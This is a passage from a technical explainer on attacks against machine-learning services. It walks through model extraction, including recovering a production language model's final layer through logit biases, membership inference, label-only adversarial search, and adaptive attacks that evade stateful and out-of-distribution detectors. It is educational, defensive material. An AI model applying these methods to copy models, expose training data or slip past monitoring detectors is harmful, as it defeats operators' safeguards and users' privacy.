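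| Query limits | Delay the attack | Limit how many records an attacker can test | Delay the attack |

Returning only the top label's score hides nothing in a two-label model, because the other score is one minus the first. Adding noise to the scores also gives little protection if the service generates new noise for every answer. An attacker can send the same photo 100 times and average the scores, which cuts the typical error from the noise to a tenth.

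### Copying a model through its answers

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes the log-odds of a class as a weighted sum of d inputs plus a constant, which leaves an attacker d + 1 unknown numbers to find. Each exact confidence gives the attacker one linear equation in those numbers, so d + 1 queries determine the whole model, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

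Suppose a logistic regression model recognises dogs from two measurements, x and y. An attacker queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets confidences for "dog" of 0.2689, 0.7311 and 0.0180. The log-odds of these confidences are −1, 1 and −4, so the model's constant is −1 and its weights are 2 for x and −3 for y. The attacker can then calculate the model's answer to any input.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy logistic models with two labels. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the original on every tested input. They also copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's online services. Copying a model for handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

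Rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack on models with several labels. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding did more to protect decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests. The attack on trees used the exact score to identify the path an input had taken, and rounding gave different paths the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees.

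An attacker who sees only labels can still find the points where the label changes. In the example, the model labels (0, 0) "cat". If y stays at 0, the label changes to "dog" at x = 0.5, and if x stays at 0, it changes at y = −1/3. The weights must therefore be in the ratio 1/0.5 to 1/(−1/3), or 2 to −3. The attacker can find each crossing by repeatedly halving an interval, and 20 halvings narrow it by a factor of about a million. Finding both crossings takes about 40 queries, compared with three when the model returns scores. The attacker can then predict the model's labels but not its scores, because doubling the constant and both weights would double the scores and leave the labels unchanged.

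For the two-label models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, this kind of attack took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. For small neural networks, about 108,200 queries per model produced copies whose outputs matched the original's on 99% of test inputs. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, this would cost $54. Hiding scores may therefore be enough to deter someone who only wants to avoid fees, but not someone trying to get past a fraud detector. Such an attacker may not need a close copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and others in which a copy that matched the original on roughly 80% of inputs was good enough to design adversarial examples that the original also misclassified.

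Large language models have far too many weights for these methods. However, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns h internal numbers into a much larger number of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Once the attacker has h independent lists of logits, every further list is a linear combination of those. The attacker can therefore find h, the width of the model, by counting the independent lists, and can then use more algebra to recover the layer itself, up to an unknown linear transformation.

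The services returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, but they let customers add a bias to any token's logit. Suppose an attacker adds 20 to a token's logit, and the token then appears among the top five, 13 ahead of the previous favourite. Without the bias, it would trail by 7. By repeating this for other tokens, the attacker can reconstruct the full list of logits.

OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues told them about it. Hiding log-probabilities would not be enough if customers could still set biases, because an attacker can search for the bias at which the top token changes. The best attack of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. The practical damage seems limited so far, since Carlini and colleagues see no immediate use for the stolen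 layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model.

### Finding out whose data a model learned from

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that the person had cancer. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed an attack with four steps:

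1. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on similar data, so that the attacker knows which records each one learned from.
2. The attacker collects the shadow models' scores for their training records and for other records.
3. The attacker trains another classifier to distinguish these two groups of scores.
4. The attacker sends the record of interest to the real service and gives the returned scores to this classifier.

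The attack works because models are often more confident about records they trained on. The table shows how often the attack was right when half of the tested records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both models had 100 classes.

| Service returns | Shopping records | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 92% | 83% |
| Top three scores | 92% | 83% |
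| All scores, rounded to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Label only | 66% | 73% |

Showing fewer scores or rounding them hardly helped. Hiding the scores entirely helped more, but the label still shows whether the model is right, and an overfitted model is right more often on its training records. Suppose a model correctly labels all of its training records but only 66% of other records. An attacker who guesses that the correctly labelled records are the training records will be right about 100% of the training records and 34% of the others, for an average of 67%.

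A change in training worked better than any of these output measures. For the shopping model, a penalty on large weights cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but also lowered the model's accuracy to 63%. The number of labels also matters. When Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that sorted the shopping records into only two classes, they did no better than guessing. This suggests that an attacker using this method would learn little from a well-trained cat/dog model.

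*MemGuard* (2019) adds noise to the classifier's confidence scores to mislead the attacker's classifier, with a formal limit on how much less useful the scores can become. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that the strongest version of this defence reduced the accuracy of a score-based attack on shopping records from 86.1% to 50.0%. MemGuard never changes the predicted label, though, so their own attack, which used only labels, was 87.4% accurate with or without the defence.

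The label-only attack measures how far a record is from the decision boundary. In logistic regression, this distance is the gap divided by the length of the weight vector. With weights of 2 and −3, that length is 3.61, so an input with a gap of 3.59 lies about 1.0 from the boundary. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore doesn't need the confidence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated the distance for shopping records by randomly changing each record and counting how often the label stayed correct, which took 10,000 queries. For small photographs, a search for the nearest boundary point matched the best score-based attack after about 2,500 queries per picture, costing about $0.25.

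These accuracies probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the models had small training sets and overfitted heavily. Tests with equal numbers of members and non-members also understate the problem of false alarms. On hospital records, the label-only attack was right 80.3% of the time and found nearly all the members, so it must also have flagged about 40% of non-members. If 10 of 1,000 people were in the training data, the attacker would have a list of about 400 names. *OSLO* (2024) also criticizes label-only attacks for struggling to find many members when few false alarms are acceptable, and proposes an attack that uses one query instead of many.

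Choquette-Choo and colleagues conclude that changing the scores cannot prevent membership inference. The only defences that consistently worked were strong penalties on large weights and differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single record on the model. Differentially private training considerably reduced accuracy unless the developers started from a model pretrained on other data.

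### Searching for adversarial examples with labels alone

Hiding scores also fails to prevent a search for adversarial examples. HopSkipJump is a search method that needs only labels. Suppose an attacker wants the service to label a dog photo "cat":

1. The attacker starts with a real cat photo and blends it with the dog photo, halving the interval between them until the blend lies almost on the boundary.
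2. The attacker adds many small random changes to the blend and notes which versions get the label "cat". Averaging the changes, with a plus sign for "cat" and a minus sign for "dog", gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from the boundary into "cat".
3. The attacker takes a step in that direction, then moves back towards the dog photo until the result is on the boundary again, now closer to the dog.
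4. The attacker repeats this until the picture is almost the same as the dog photo but still gets the label "cat".

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report that, among attacks on CIFAR-10 that aim for a chosen label, NES, which uses scores, took 861 queries on average, and HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, took 1,063. Among attacks that accept any wrong label, one that used scores took 67 queries and the fastest label-only attack took 146. Score-based and label-only attacks measured the size of a change differently, so the comparison is rough, but withholding scores seems to raise the number of queries much less for these attacks than it does for copying a model.

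A daily limit of 100 queries per account would spread HopSkipJump's 1,063 queries over 11 days. An attacker with 11 accounts could finish in one day, so a limit is useful only if new accounts are hard to get.

### Watching for similar queries

Steps 1 and 2 produce hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely send. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes keeping a history of queries so the service can detect an attack while the attacker is still building the adversarial example. The history can't expose someone who builds the example on a copied model and sends only the finished picture, so the proposal also relies on other defences against such transfers.

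Feng and colleagues describe a later detector, Blacklight, which reduces each picture to 50 short codes computed from groups of pixels. It rejects a new picture if its codes are too similar to those of an earlier one from any account, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. In their tests, it stopped every standard attack, with a false alarm rate of 0.2% on about a million pictures.

They then designed attacks that learn from the rejections. The attacker sends pictures with random changes of a certain size and counts how many the detector rejects. If it rejects too many, the attacker makes the changes larger. Otherwise, the attacker makes them smaller. This finds roughly the smallest change that gets through. The attacker then runs a standard search with changes of that size and replaces any rejected query with a new one. The table gives the success rates against Blacklight, with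 the average number of queries in successful attacks in brackets.

| Attack | Information used | Standard | Adapted, CIFAR-10 | Adapted, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Scores | 0% | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| SurFree | Labels | 0% | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Labels | 0% | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

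The detector did make some attacks harder. HopSkipJump failed on half of the ImageNet pictures, and its successful attacks cost about $18 more than they would have without a detector. But the operator has to stop every method, because the attacker can choose whichever one works best.

A stricter detection threshold raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack tested on CIFAR-10 still succeeded more than 63% of the time. At those rates, a service that checks 10,000 legitimate photos a day would wrongly reject 90 instead of 20. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of stateful detectors, so tuning cannot fully remove the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

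### What a refusal gives away

The adapted attacks work because any detector that openly rejects queries reveals one more bit per query: which side of its threshold the query fell on. For example, an attacker could blend an invoice with a cat photo and use each query to halve the interval between an accepted blend and a rejected one. Ten queries would locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the way between the two pictures. An attacker who can run the detector privately doesn't need these answers.

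The service could hide the rejection by returning a random label. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker may recognise random answers from their distribution. Random labels can also cause errors when there is no attack. If a user sends the same dog photo twice, the detector may treat the second copy as an attack, and the service may return the label "cat".

If a service disguised rejections as real answers, honest users and their programs couldn't tell the difference any more than an attacker could, so it seems best to refuse openly but explain little. The service can give a specific reason when an input breaks a published form rule, such as a file size limit, because an attacker could read those rules anyway. All other refusals can share one message and take the same amount of time, while the exact reason goes to the operator's log. The attacker still learns that the query failed,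 but not which check rejected it or by how much.

### What honest users lose

A customer who receives only labels can't apply Chow's rule. The veterinary practice would accept a label only if its confidence is at least 0.9, while another customer with less serious errors might accept 0.7. The service could apply the threshold for them and return either a label or "unsure". But if customers can choose a new threshold for every query, an attacker can use the answers to find the hidden score. There are about 5,000 possible four-decimal scores between 0.5 and 1, so 13 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. The service should therefore fix the threshold for each account and make it hard to change.

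Customers who use language models as classifiers would lose more, because biases let them favour the allowed labels and log-probabilities let them calculate how much probability the model gave to those labels. A low total warns them that none of the labels fits. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing queries that use biases and log-probabilities together. The second option would preserve both functions for customers who can send an extra query and use each function separately.

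Returning only labels mainly makes an attack slower and more expensive. Feng and colleagues give $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries as typical for online services, so the 1,063 queries for HopSkipJump cost at most $1.60. Removing the scores from a public pet classifier would take useful information from every customer and make an attack only slightly more expensive. Label-only answers are easier to justify for a fraud detector whose users never see the scores, or for a small model that an attacker could otherwise copy with 41 queries.

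## How adversarial inputs get past detectors

An attacker who has found an adversarial example still has to get it past any detector the operator has added. It is tempting to think that this will be hard:

1. Adversarial examples are unnatural inputs.
2. Detectors find unnatural inputs.
3. Detectors will therefore find adversarial examples.

An adversarial input can look unusual by one measure and normal by another. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested detectors on CIFAR-10 pictures with small adversarial changes. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance flagged 98% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, but one based on confidence flagged none.

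Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, looked for the source of the differences that detectors find between adversarial and ordinary pictures. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the pixels near the border are almost always zero, and adversarial changes usually raise some of them slightly. One published detector worked because of this. It found no difference between original and adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border, and attackers could evade it on digits by limiting which parts of the picture they changed. Another detector measured how close a picture's features were to those of training pictures with the same label. For 80% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, the adversarial version looked more typical by this measure than the original did.

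The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the attacker will make the same pictures whether or not there is a detector.

### One search with two goals

An adaptive attacker, like the one who knew about PercepGuard, wants a wrong label and an ordinary detector score, and can combine the two goals in one optimisation:

minimise L(x′) + λ · S(x′) such that no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε

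To fool both the classifier and the detector, an attacker can alter a picture x into a new picture x′ that makes the sum L(x′) + λS(x′) as low as possible. L is low when the classifier gives x′ a wrong label, S is the detector's strangeness score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the detector. A program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the sum, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

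Suppose an attacker can change a dog photo in two ways, with strengths a and b, within the budget a² + b² ≤ 1. The "dog" logit leads the "cat" logit by L = 4 − 4a − 3b, so the label changes when L falls below zero. The detector rejects any picture whose score, 44 + 10a − 10b, is 45 or more. The table gives the best attack for three values of λ.

| λ | a | b | Lead of "dog" | Detector score | Result |
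|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 46 | "cat", but rejected |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 42 | "cat", and accepted |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34 | Accepted, but still "dog" |

With λ at 0, the attacker ignores the detector and gets caught. At 0.1, the attacker gives up a little of the wrong label's lead over "dog" and gets past both the classifier and the detector. At 0.4, the search uses the whole budget to make the picture look ordinary. An attacker who doesn't know which λ will work can try several and keep whichever picture succeeds.

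The search for an adversarial input works best if the detector's score changes smoothly with the pixels. Most detectors' scores do, because they come from the same kind of network as the classifier's logits.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- An unaware attacker targets the classifier and does not know that there is a detector.
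- A fully informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the developer trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a similar one, attack that, and hope that the results carry over.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse against an attacker unaware of the detector than their developers had expected, even though this attacker should be the easiest to stop. The developers had mostly tested them with older, weaker attacks. One detector, a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

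The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two were useful only on simple datasets. The table gives four examples. The size of a change is its L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), averaged over the pictures.

| Detector | Data | Unaware attacks caught | Change needed without the detector | Change needed to defeat it |
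|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the picture | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Random variation (dropout) | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Getting past the third detector required 34% more change to the pictures, but people still couldn't tell the altered ones from the originals. Getting past the fourth required nearly visible changes to digits.

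Carlini and Wagner also recommend that developers report how many attacks a detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1%. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because a detector with 60% accuracy might catch many attacks and reject no ordinary pictures, or it might catch most attacks but also reject a large share of ordinary pictures.

### An extra label for attacks

A developer can add a label for attacks, which researchers sometimes call a NULL class, just as they can add an "other" label for stray inputs. Carlini and Wagner tested a version by Grosse and others, in which the developer trains an ordinary network, creates adversarial examples against it, and then trains a new network on the original pictures plus the adversarial examples, with the new label assigned to every adversarial example.

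On handwritten digits, the new network put 98.5% of the images made to fool the old network in the extra class and labeled half of the rest correctly. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the new network, it succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, the change per pixel rose from 0.073 to 0.081.

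The extra class changed the attacker's task only slightly, because the logit for the target digit now has to exceed ten others instead of nine. The network had learned to recognise attacks on its predecessor, which are only a small part of the images that can fool it.

An attacker who did not know the defender's parameters did almost as well as one who did, so keeping them secret would not have helped much. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. Adversarial examples made on the attacker's own network fooled the defender's network 98% of the time. That was the same rate as with no defence, though the changes were 4% larger. On CIFAR-10, for which the developers had claimed no protection, catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures.

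If the detector is a separate network, the attacker can join it to the classifier and attack the combination. For a classifier with N labels, Carlini and Wagner defined a function G with N + 1 outputs:

- For each real label i, G(x)_i is the classifier's logit for that label.
- For the extra output, G(x)_(N+1) = (D(x) + 1) · (the largest of the classifier's logits),

where D(x) is the detector's own logit, positive if it considers the picture adversarial. Suppose the classifier gives an altered dog photo logits of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". If D is 0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, which exceeds both, so G reports an attack. If D is −0.5, the extra output is 2.5 and G returns "cat". As long as the largest logit is positive, any picture that G labels "cat" is one that the classifier labels "cat" and the detector accepts. An existing attack on ordinary classifiers can then search G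 without modification, and it succeeded on every digit.

The form of G must keep its outputs similar in size. If one part of the sum varies a thousandfold while another barely changes, no single weight balances them, and the search fails even though suitable images exist.

### Comparing predictions on altered copies

Other detectors assume that an adversarial change is fragile. Feature squeezing, for example, makes a simplified copy of the picture, with fewer colours or some smoothing, and rejects the input if the model's predictions on the two versions differ too much. The model should label an ordinary dog photo "dog" in both versions, but it may label an adversarial one "cat" with a confidence of 0.97 and then "dog" once smoothing has removed the attacker's careful pixel changes.

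Carlini and Wagner tested a simple, related defense that blurs each image before classifying it, replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block. Blurring undid 80% of the attacks that had only just succeeded. An attacker who didn't know about the blur had to make changes three times as large for the wrong label to survive it. But averaging is the same kind of calculation the network's layers perform, so a fully informed attacker can treat the blur as an extra first layer. When Carlini and Wagner attacked this longer network, the average change was no larger than without the blur.

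A detector that compares the original input with a copy is harder to fool, because the attacker needs the wrong label on both. The attacker can minimise the sum of the two losses. The blur experiment does not show how much larger the changes would have to be, but results for a detector based on random variation give a rough estimate.

That detector runs the classifier about 30 times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time, and rejects the picture if the predictions vary too much. It caught 95% of attacks made without knowledge of it on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a combined function like G, and the detector still caught 60% of the results. They found that the measure of variation used softmax values instead of logits, which made its size so uneven that the search could not balance the two goals. They then used a simpler goal, which was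 to make many randomly reduced versions of the network all return the target label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The detector did make attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as usual, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break. The failed first attempt may matter more to anyone reading about a new detector, because a detector can survive a badly designed adaptive attack and still be easy to defeat.

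### TriScore against an attacker who knows it

Detectors have become more elaborate since these 2017 experiments. TriScore, for example, combines three measurements, so an attacker has to make all three look normal at once. Gursoy and Mansard tested whether this is difficult by attacking their own detector.

The attacker had full access to TriScore and its settings, and could change each pixel by at most 4/255 over up to 40 steps. At each step, the attack increased the classifier's error on the true label and lowered the TriScore. It scaled the directions for these two goals to the same length before combining them, so that the weight λ alone set the balance. One of TriScore's three measurements, the fragility of the decision, contains a term that takes a lot of computation to differentiate, so the attack treated this term as a constant when calculating each step. The detector's threshold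 was set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures.

The table gives the share of 2,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifier mislabelled and the detector accepted.

| Network | λ = 0 (detector ignored) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
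| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

At the best λ for each network, the attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of the pictures. The largest gain was on Swin-T, where the detector had seemed most effective. As in the dog example, too much weight on the detector makes the attack fail. ResNet-50 had mislabelled 488 of the 2,000 pictures (24.4%) before any attack, so the attack achieved almost nothing at λ = 4. Among the pictures each network had labelled correctly at first, the best attack succeeded on 85% to 99%.

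The best attacks changed the classifier's label on at least 99.7% of those pictures, but how often they also evaded the detector varied. Combining three signals made evasion somewhat harder on ViT-B/16 but hardly any harder on the other three networks.

The results for λ = 0 depend on the choice of unaware attack. At the same 5% false alarm rate, TriScore flagged only 6.8% of the pooled images from Gursoy and Mansard's other attacks on Swin-T, and between 6.4% and 13.2% across the four networks. An operator who saw only the 16.3% figure would greatly overestimate the detector, even against attackers who know nothing about it.

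Switching to another detector after the attack would probably not have helped. Gursoy and Mansard report that at least 99% of the images designed to evade TriScore also evaded several standard detectors, including those based on confidence, the maximum logit and energy, even though the images were not optimised against them. TriScore uses energy as one of its three signals, so it is unsurprising that the attack also worked to some extent against similar scores.

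### Pictures that only the model recognises

The attacks so far make small changes that turn a right label into a wrong one. Borji studies the reverse. The attacker makes a large, visible change, the model keeps its original label, and people can no longer tell what the picture shows. Formally, the altered picture x′ must satisfy

distance(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y

where y is the correct label of the original and f(x′) is the model's answer. The usual budget is an upper limit on the change, but ε_l is a lower limit. Applied to the pet classifier, the result would be a cat photo that has dissolved into coloured noise and still gets the label "cat".

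One attack alters a picture until people can't recognise it, while the network keeps giving it the original label. A system should refuse such a picture, because nobody could confirm the label. Nguyen and colleagues' unrecognisable images caused the same problem, but this attack starts from a real photograph. In a small trial, five people recognised 85% of the original CIFAR-10 pictures but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones. The network gave the original label every time, with a confidence of about 1.

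With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, detectors based on confidence and energy flagged none of the pictures, because Borji made them with a search that favors a high probability for the original label. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all the pictures, even though it caught only 70% of ordinary out-of-distribution pictures of house numbers.

Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's sum, with weight λ. These are the results for a ResNet-18 network:

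| λ | Model keeps the label | Flagged by the Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% |

A tiny weight was enough to take detection from 100% to 0%, and the changes to the pictures stayed just as large. The attacker needed to know only the type of detector, not its parameters, because a second Mahalanobis detector fitted to different data missed the same pictures.

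The detector's perfect score before the adaptive attack also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, it flagged only 43% to 50% of the pictures from an attacker who made no attempt to evade it. A nearest-neighbour detector that compares the directions of feature vectors never flagged the standard pictures.

One variant, with a separate covariance matrix for each class, seemed to resist the adaptive attack. Borji traced this to its threshold, which had been set on the same pictures used to fit the detector. On new pictures, the variant's false alarm rate was 77%. With a threshold set on held-out pictures, it failed like the others. Anyone who reads that a detector withstands attacks should therefore check its false alarm rate on new data.

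A classifier trained on adversarial examples correctly labeled 45% of pictures with small adversarial changes, but the large-change attack still succeeded every time. Most of the study's results are for CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet tests covered only ten classes. Even so, the results show that a detector can separate two groups of pictures perfectly and still give no protection against an attacker who knows about it.

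### Making the foreign familiar, or the valid foreign

An attacker can also leave the classifier alone and target only the detector. With S(x) as the strangeness score and δ as a small change, there are two opposite attacks:

- To make a foreign input look familiar, choose δ so that S(x + δ) is as low as possible. An altered invoice then passes as a pet photo and gets the label "cat".
- To make a valid input look foreign, choose δ so that S(x + δ) is as high as possible. An altered cat photo then gets no answer.

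Both attacks are simpler than getting a dog classified as a "cat", because the attacker has to fool only the detector, not the classifier as well. In the first attack, every label is wrong for an invoice, so the input only has to pass the detector. In the second, the label doesn't matter because the system never returns it.

The second attack denies service by triggering false alarms. The veterinary practice pays €2 for each photo that a receptionist checks, so someone who gets 1,000 altered pet photos flagged costs it €2,000. Setting the false alarm rate at 5% limits it only for ordinary photos, and an attacker can push the rate on altered ones much higher. A stricter threshold makes the first attack harder but the second easier.

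Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured both attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over six OOD datasets, for three limits on how much an attack can change each pixel. fDBD estimates how far an input's features are from the classifier's decision boundaries. PRO searches for the small change to each input that makes it look least familiar, and uses the resulting score. ROSS is Stoica and colleagues' own method.

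| Detector | Foreign made familiar: 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Valid made foreign: 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 68.4 | 48.7 | 27.9 |
| Energy | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 | 72.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 |
| PRO with fDBD | 74.9 | 47.6 | 19.6 | 82.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| ROSS with confidence | 77.7 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 77.7 | 69.7 | 52.3 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0 | 74.6 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 59.1 |

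An AUROC of 3.8% is much worse than guessing: the detector scored an altered picture from outside CIFAR-10 as more familiar than a genuine CIFAR-10 picture about 96% of the time. An operator who tightened the detector's threshold would usually reject real users' pictures before the attacker's.

The detector PRO is much more robust to attacks that make inputs seem less familiar than to attacks that make them seem more familiar. It already searches for the change that makes an input seem least familiar, so an attacker who pushes the same way gains less. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its AUROC is 54.1% under the first kind of attack and 19.6% under the second. A paper that tests only the first kind could therefore make such a detector look more robust than it is.

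### Smoothing the detector's score

ROSS is among the strongest recent replies to these attacks. It works with an existing classifier and an existing score, here written so that a high value means "familiar", and has four steps:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add different random noise to each.
2. Calculate the familiarity score of every copy.
3. Take the median of the scores, and the median distance of the scores from that median, which measures how unstable they are.
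4. If the median is above a threshold that 95% of ordinary pictures pass, add a bonus that is larger when the scores are stable.

The median score of the noisy copies helps because a few extreme scores barely move it. An attacker has to shift the scores of about half the copies, and a change that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels won't do that. Stoica and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 that scores fluctuate more around unfamiliar inputs than around familiar ones, and the bonus relies on this tendency.

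If M is the median, T the threshold and m the instability, a picture with M above T gets the score

T + (M − T) · (1 + w/m)

where w is a fixed weight, set to 0.05 in the main experiments. Suppose T is 0.6 and we use five copies instead of 25. A cat photo scores 0.77, 0.79, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83, so M is 0.80, m is 0.02, and the final score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.3. An invoice scores 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.92. Its median is also 0.80, but m is 0.10, so its final score is only 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9. A picture with a median below 0.6 gets no bonus and keeps its median as its score. Without this condition, a foreign picture with low but very stable scores would benefit from its stability.

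ROSS does about equally well against both attacks. With confidence as the base score, it raises the AUROC from 3.8% to 52.7% against the attack that makes foreign inputs look familiar, at a budget of 8/255, but this is still close to guessing. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the best result under the same attack was 44.7%, which is worse than guessing. Stoica and colleagues report no attacks on ImageNet networks.

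The noise also makes the detector worse on unattacked pictures. The next table shows this for ROSS on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the base score.

| Amount of noise | AUROC without an attack | AUROC, foreign made familiar at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 for their main experiments. A service that expects few attacks might reasonably prefer 0.05, which loses less than two points on ordinary inputs compared with 0.025 and more than doubles the AUROC under attack. The last row shows why robustness alone is a poor goal. A detector that returned random scores would have an AUROC of about 50% under every attack, and ROSS is not much better with a noise level of 0.25.

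Running time is a smaller concern. A graphics card can process the 25 copies together, so the time per picture rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

A more serious concern is that the attacks may have been too weak. In the main tests, the attacker targeted the base score of a single picture, not the median over noisy copies or the stability bonus. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS itself that averages over random copies, but only on CIFAR-10, with five copies and a budget of 4/255. This attack was weaker than the main one, leaving the detector's AUROC about three points higher. They argue that with so little noise, the base score already gives the attacker a precise direction, and averaging makes that direction less certain.

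An attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the simpler attack that ignores it, so the knowledge can't be a disadvantage. If an adaptive attack does worse than the simpler one, it may just be a poor attack, as the first attempt against the dropout detector was. Another adaptive attack might, for example, search for a foreign picture whose scores are both high and stable, to get the bonus. Until someone has tried several such attacks, the AUROC values for ROSS are best read as upper limits.

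### Proven limits on confidence

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can raise the model's confidence above some value, so it doesn't depend on whether the developer tried a good enough attack. Gursoy and Mansard cite work by Meinke and others on certified detectors but don't claim that TriScore is certified.

The proof is short for a simple model. Suppose the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to 50. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the gap can't change by more than 50ε. Take an invoice with a gap of 0.4, which gives a confidence of 0.60:

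| Budget ε | Largest possible gap | Largest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| 8/255 | 1.97 | 0.88 |
| 16/255 | 3.54 | 0.97 |

If the service answers only when confidence is at least 0.9, it is guaranteed to refuse this invoice after any change of up to 8/255 per pixel. This guarantee does not hold for changes of up to 16/255.

In a deep network, the developer has to carry such limits through every layer. They tend to loosen along the way, and in an ordinary network they may end up allowing a confidence of almost 1. The developer may therefore have to train the network to keep the limits tight without lowering its confidence on real cats and dogs.

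A certificate also covers only the invoices for which the developer calculated it, and the next invoice may start with a larger gap. The developer can't prove a low limit for the invoice that the model labels "cat" with a confidence of 0.982 before anyone has altered it. The service can't solve this problem by calculating a limit for each upload, because it receives only the altered picture and doesn't know whether the original was an invoice or a cat.

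The guarantee also covers only changes no larger than ε. As with image-scaling attacks, an attacker has a reason to keep the changes small only if someone looks at the uploads.

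## Whether detecting adversarial inputs is easier than classifying them

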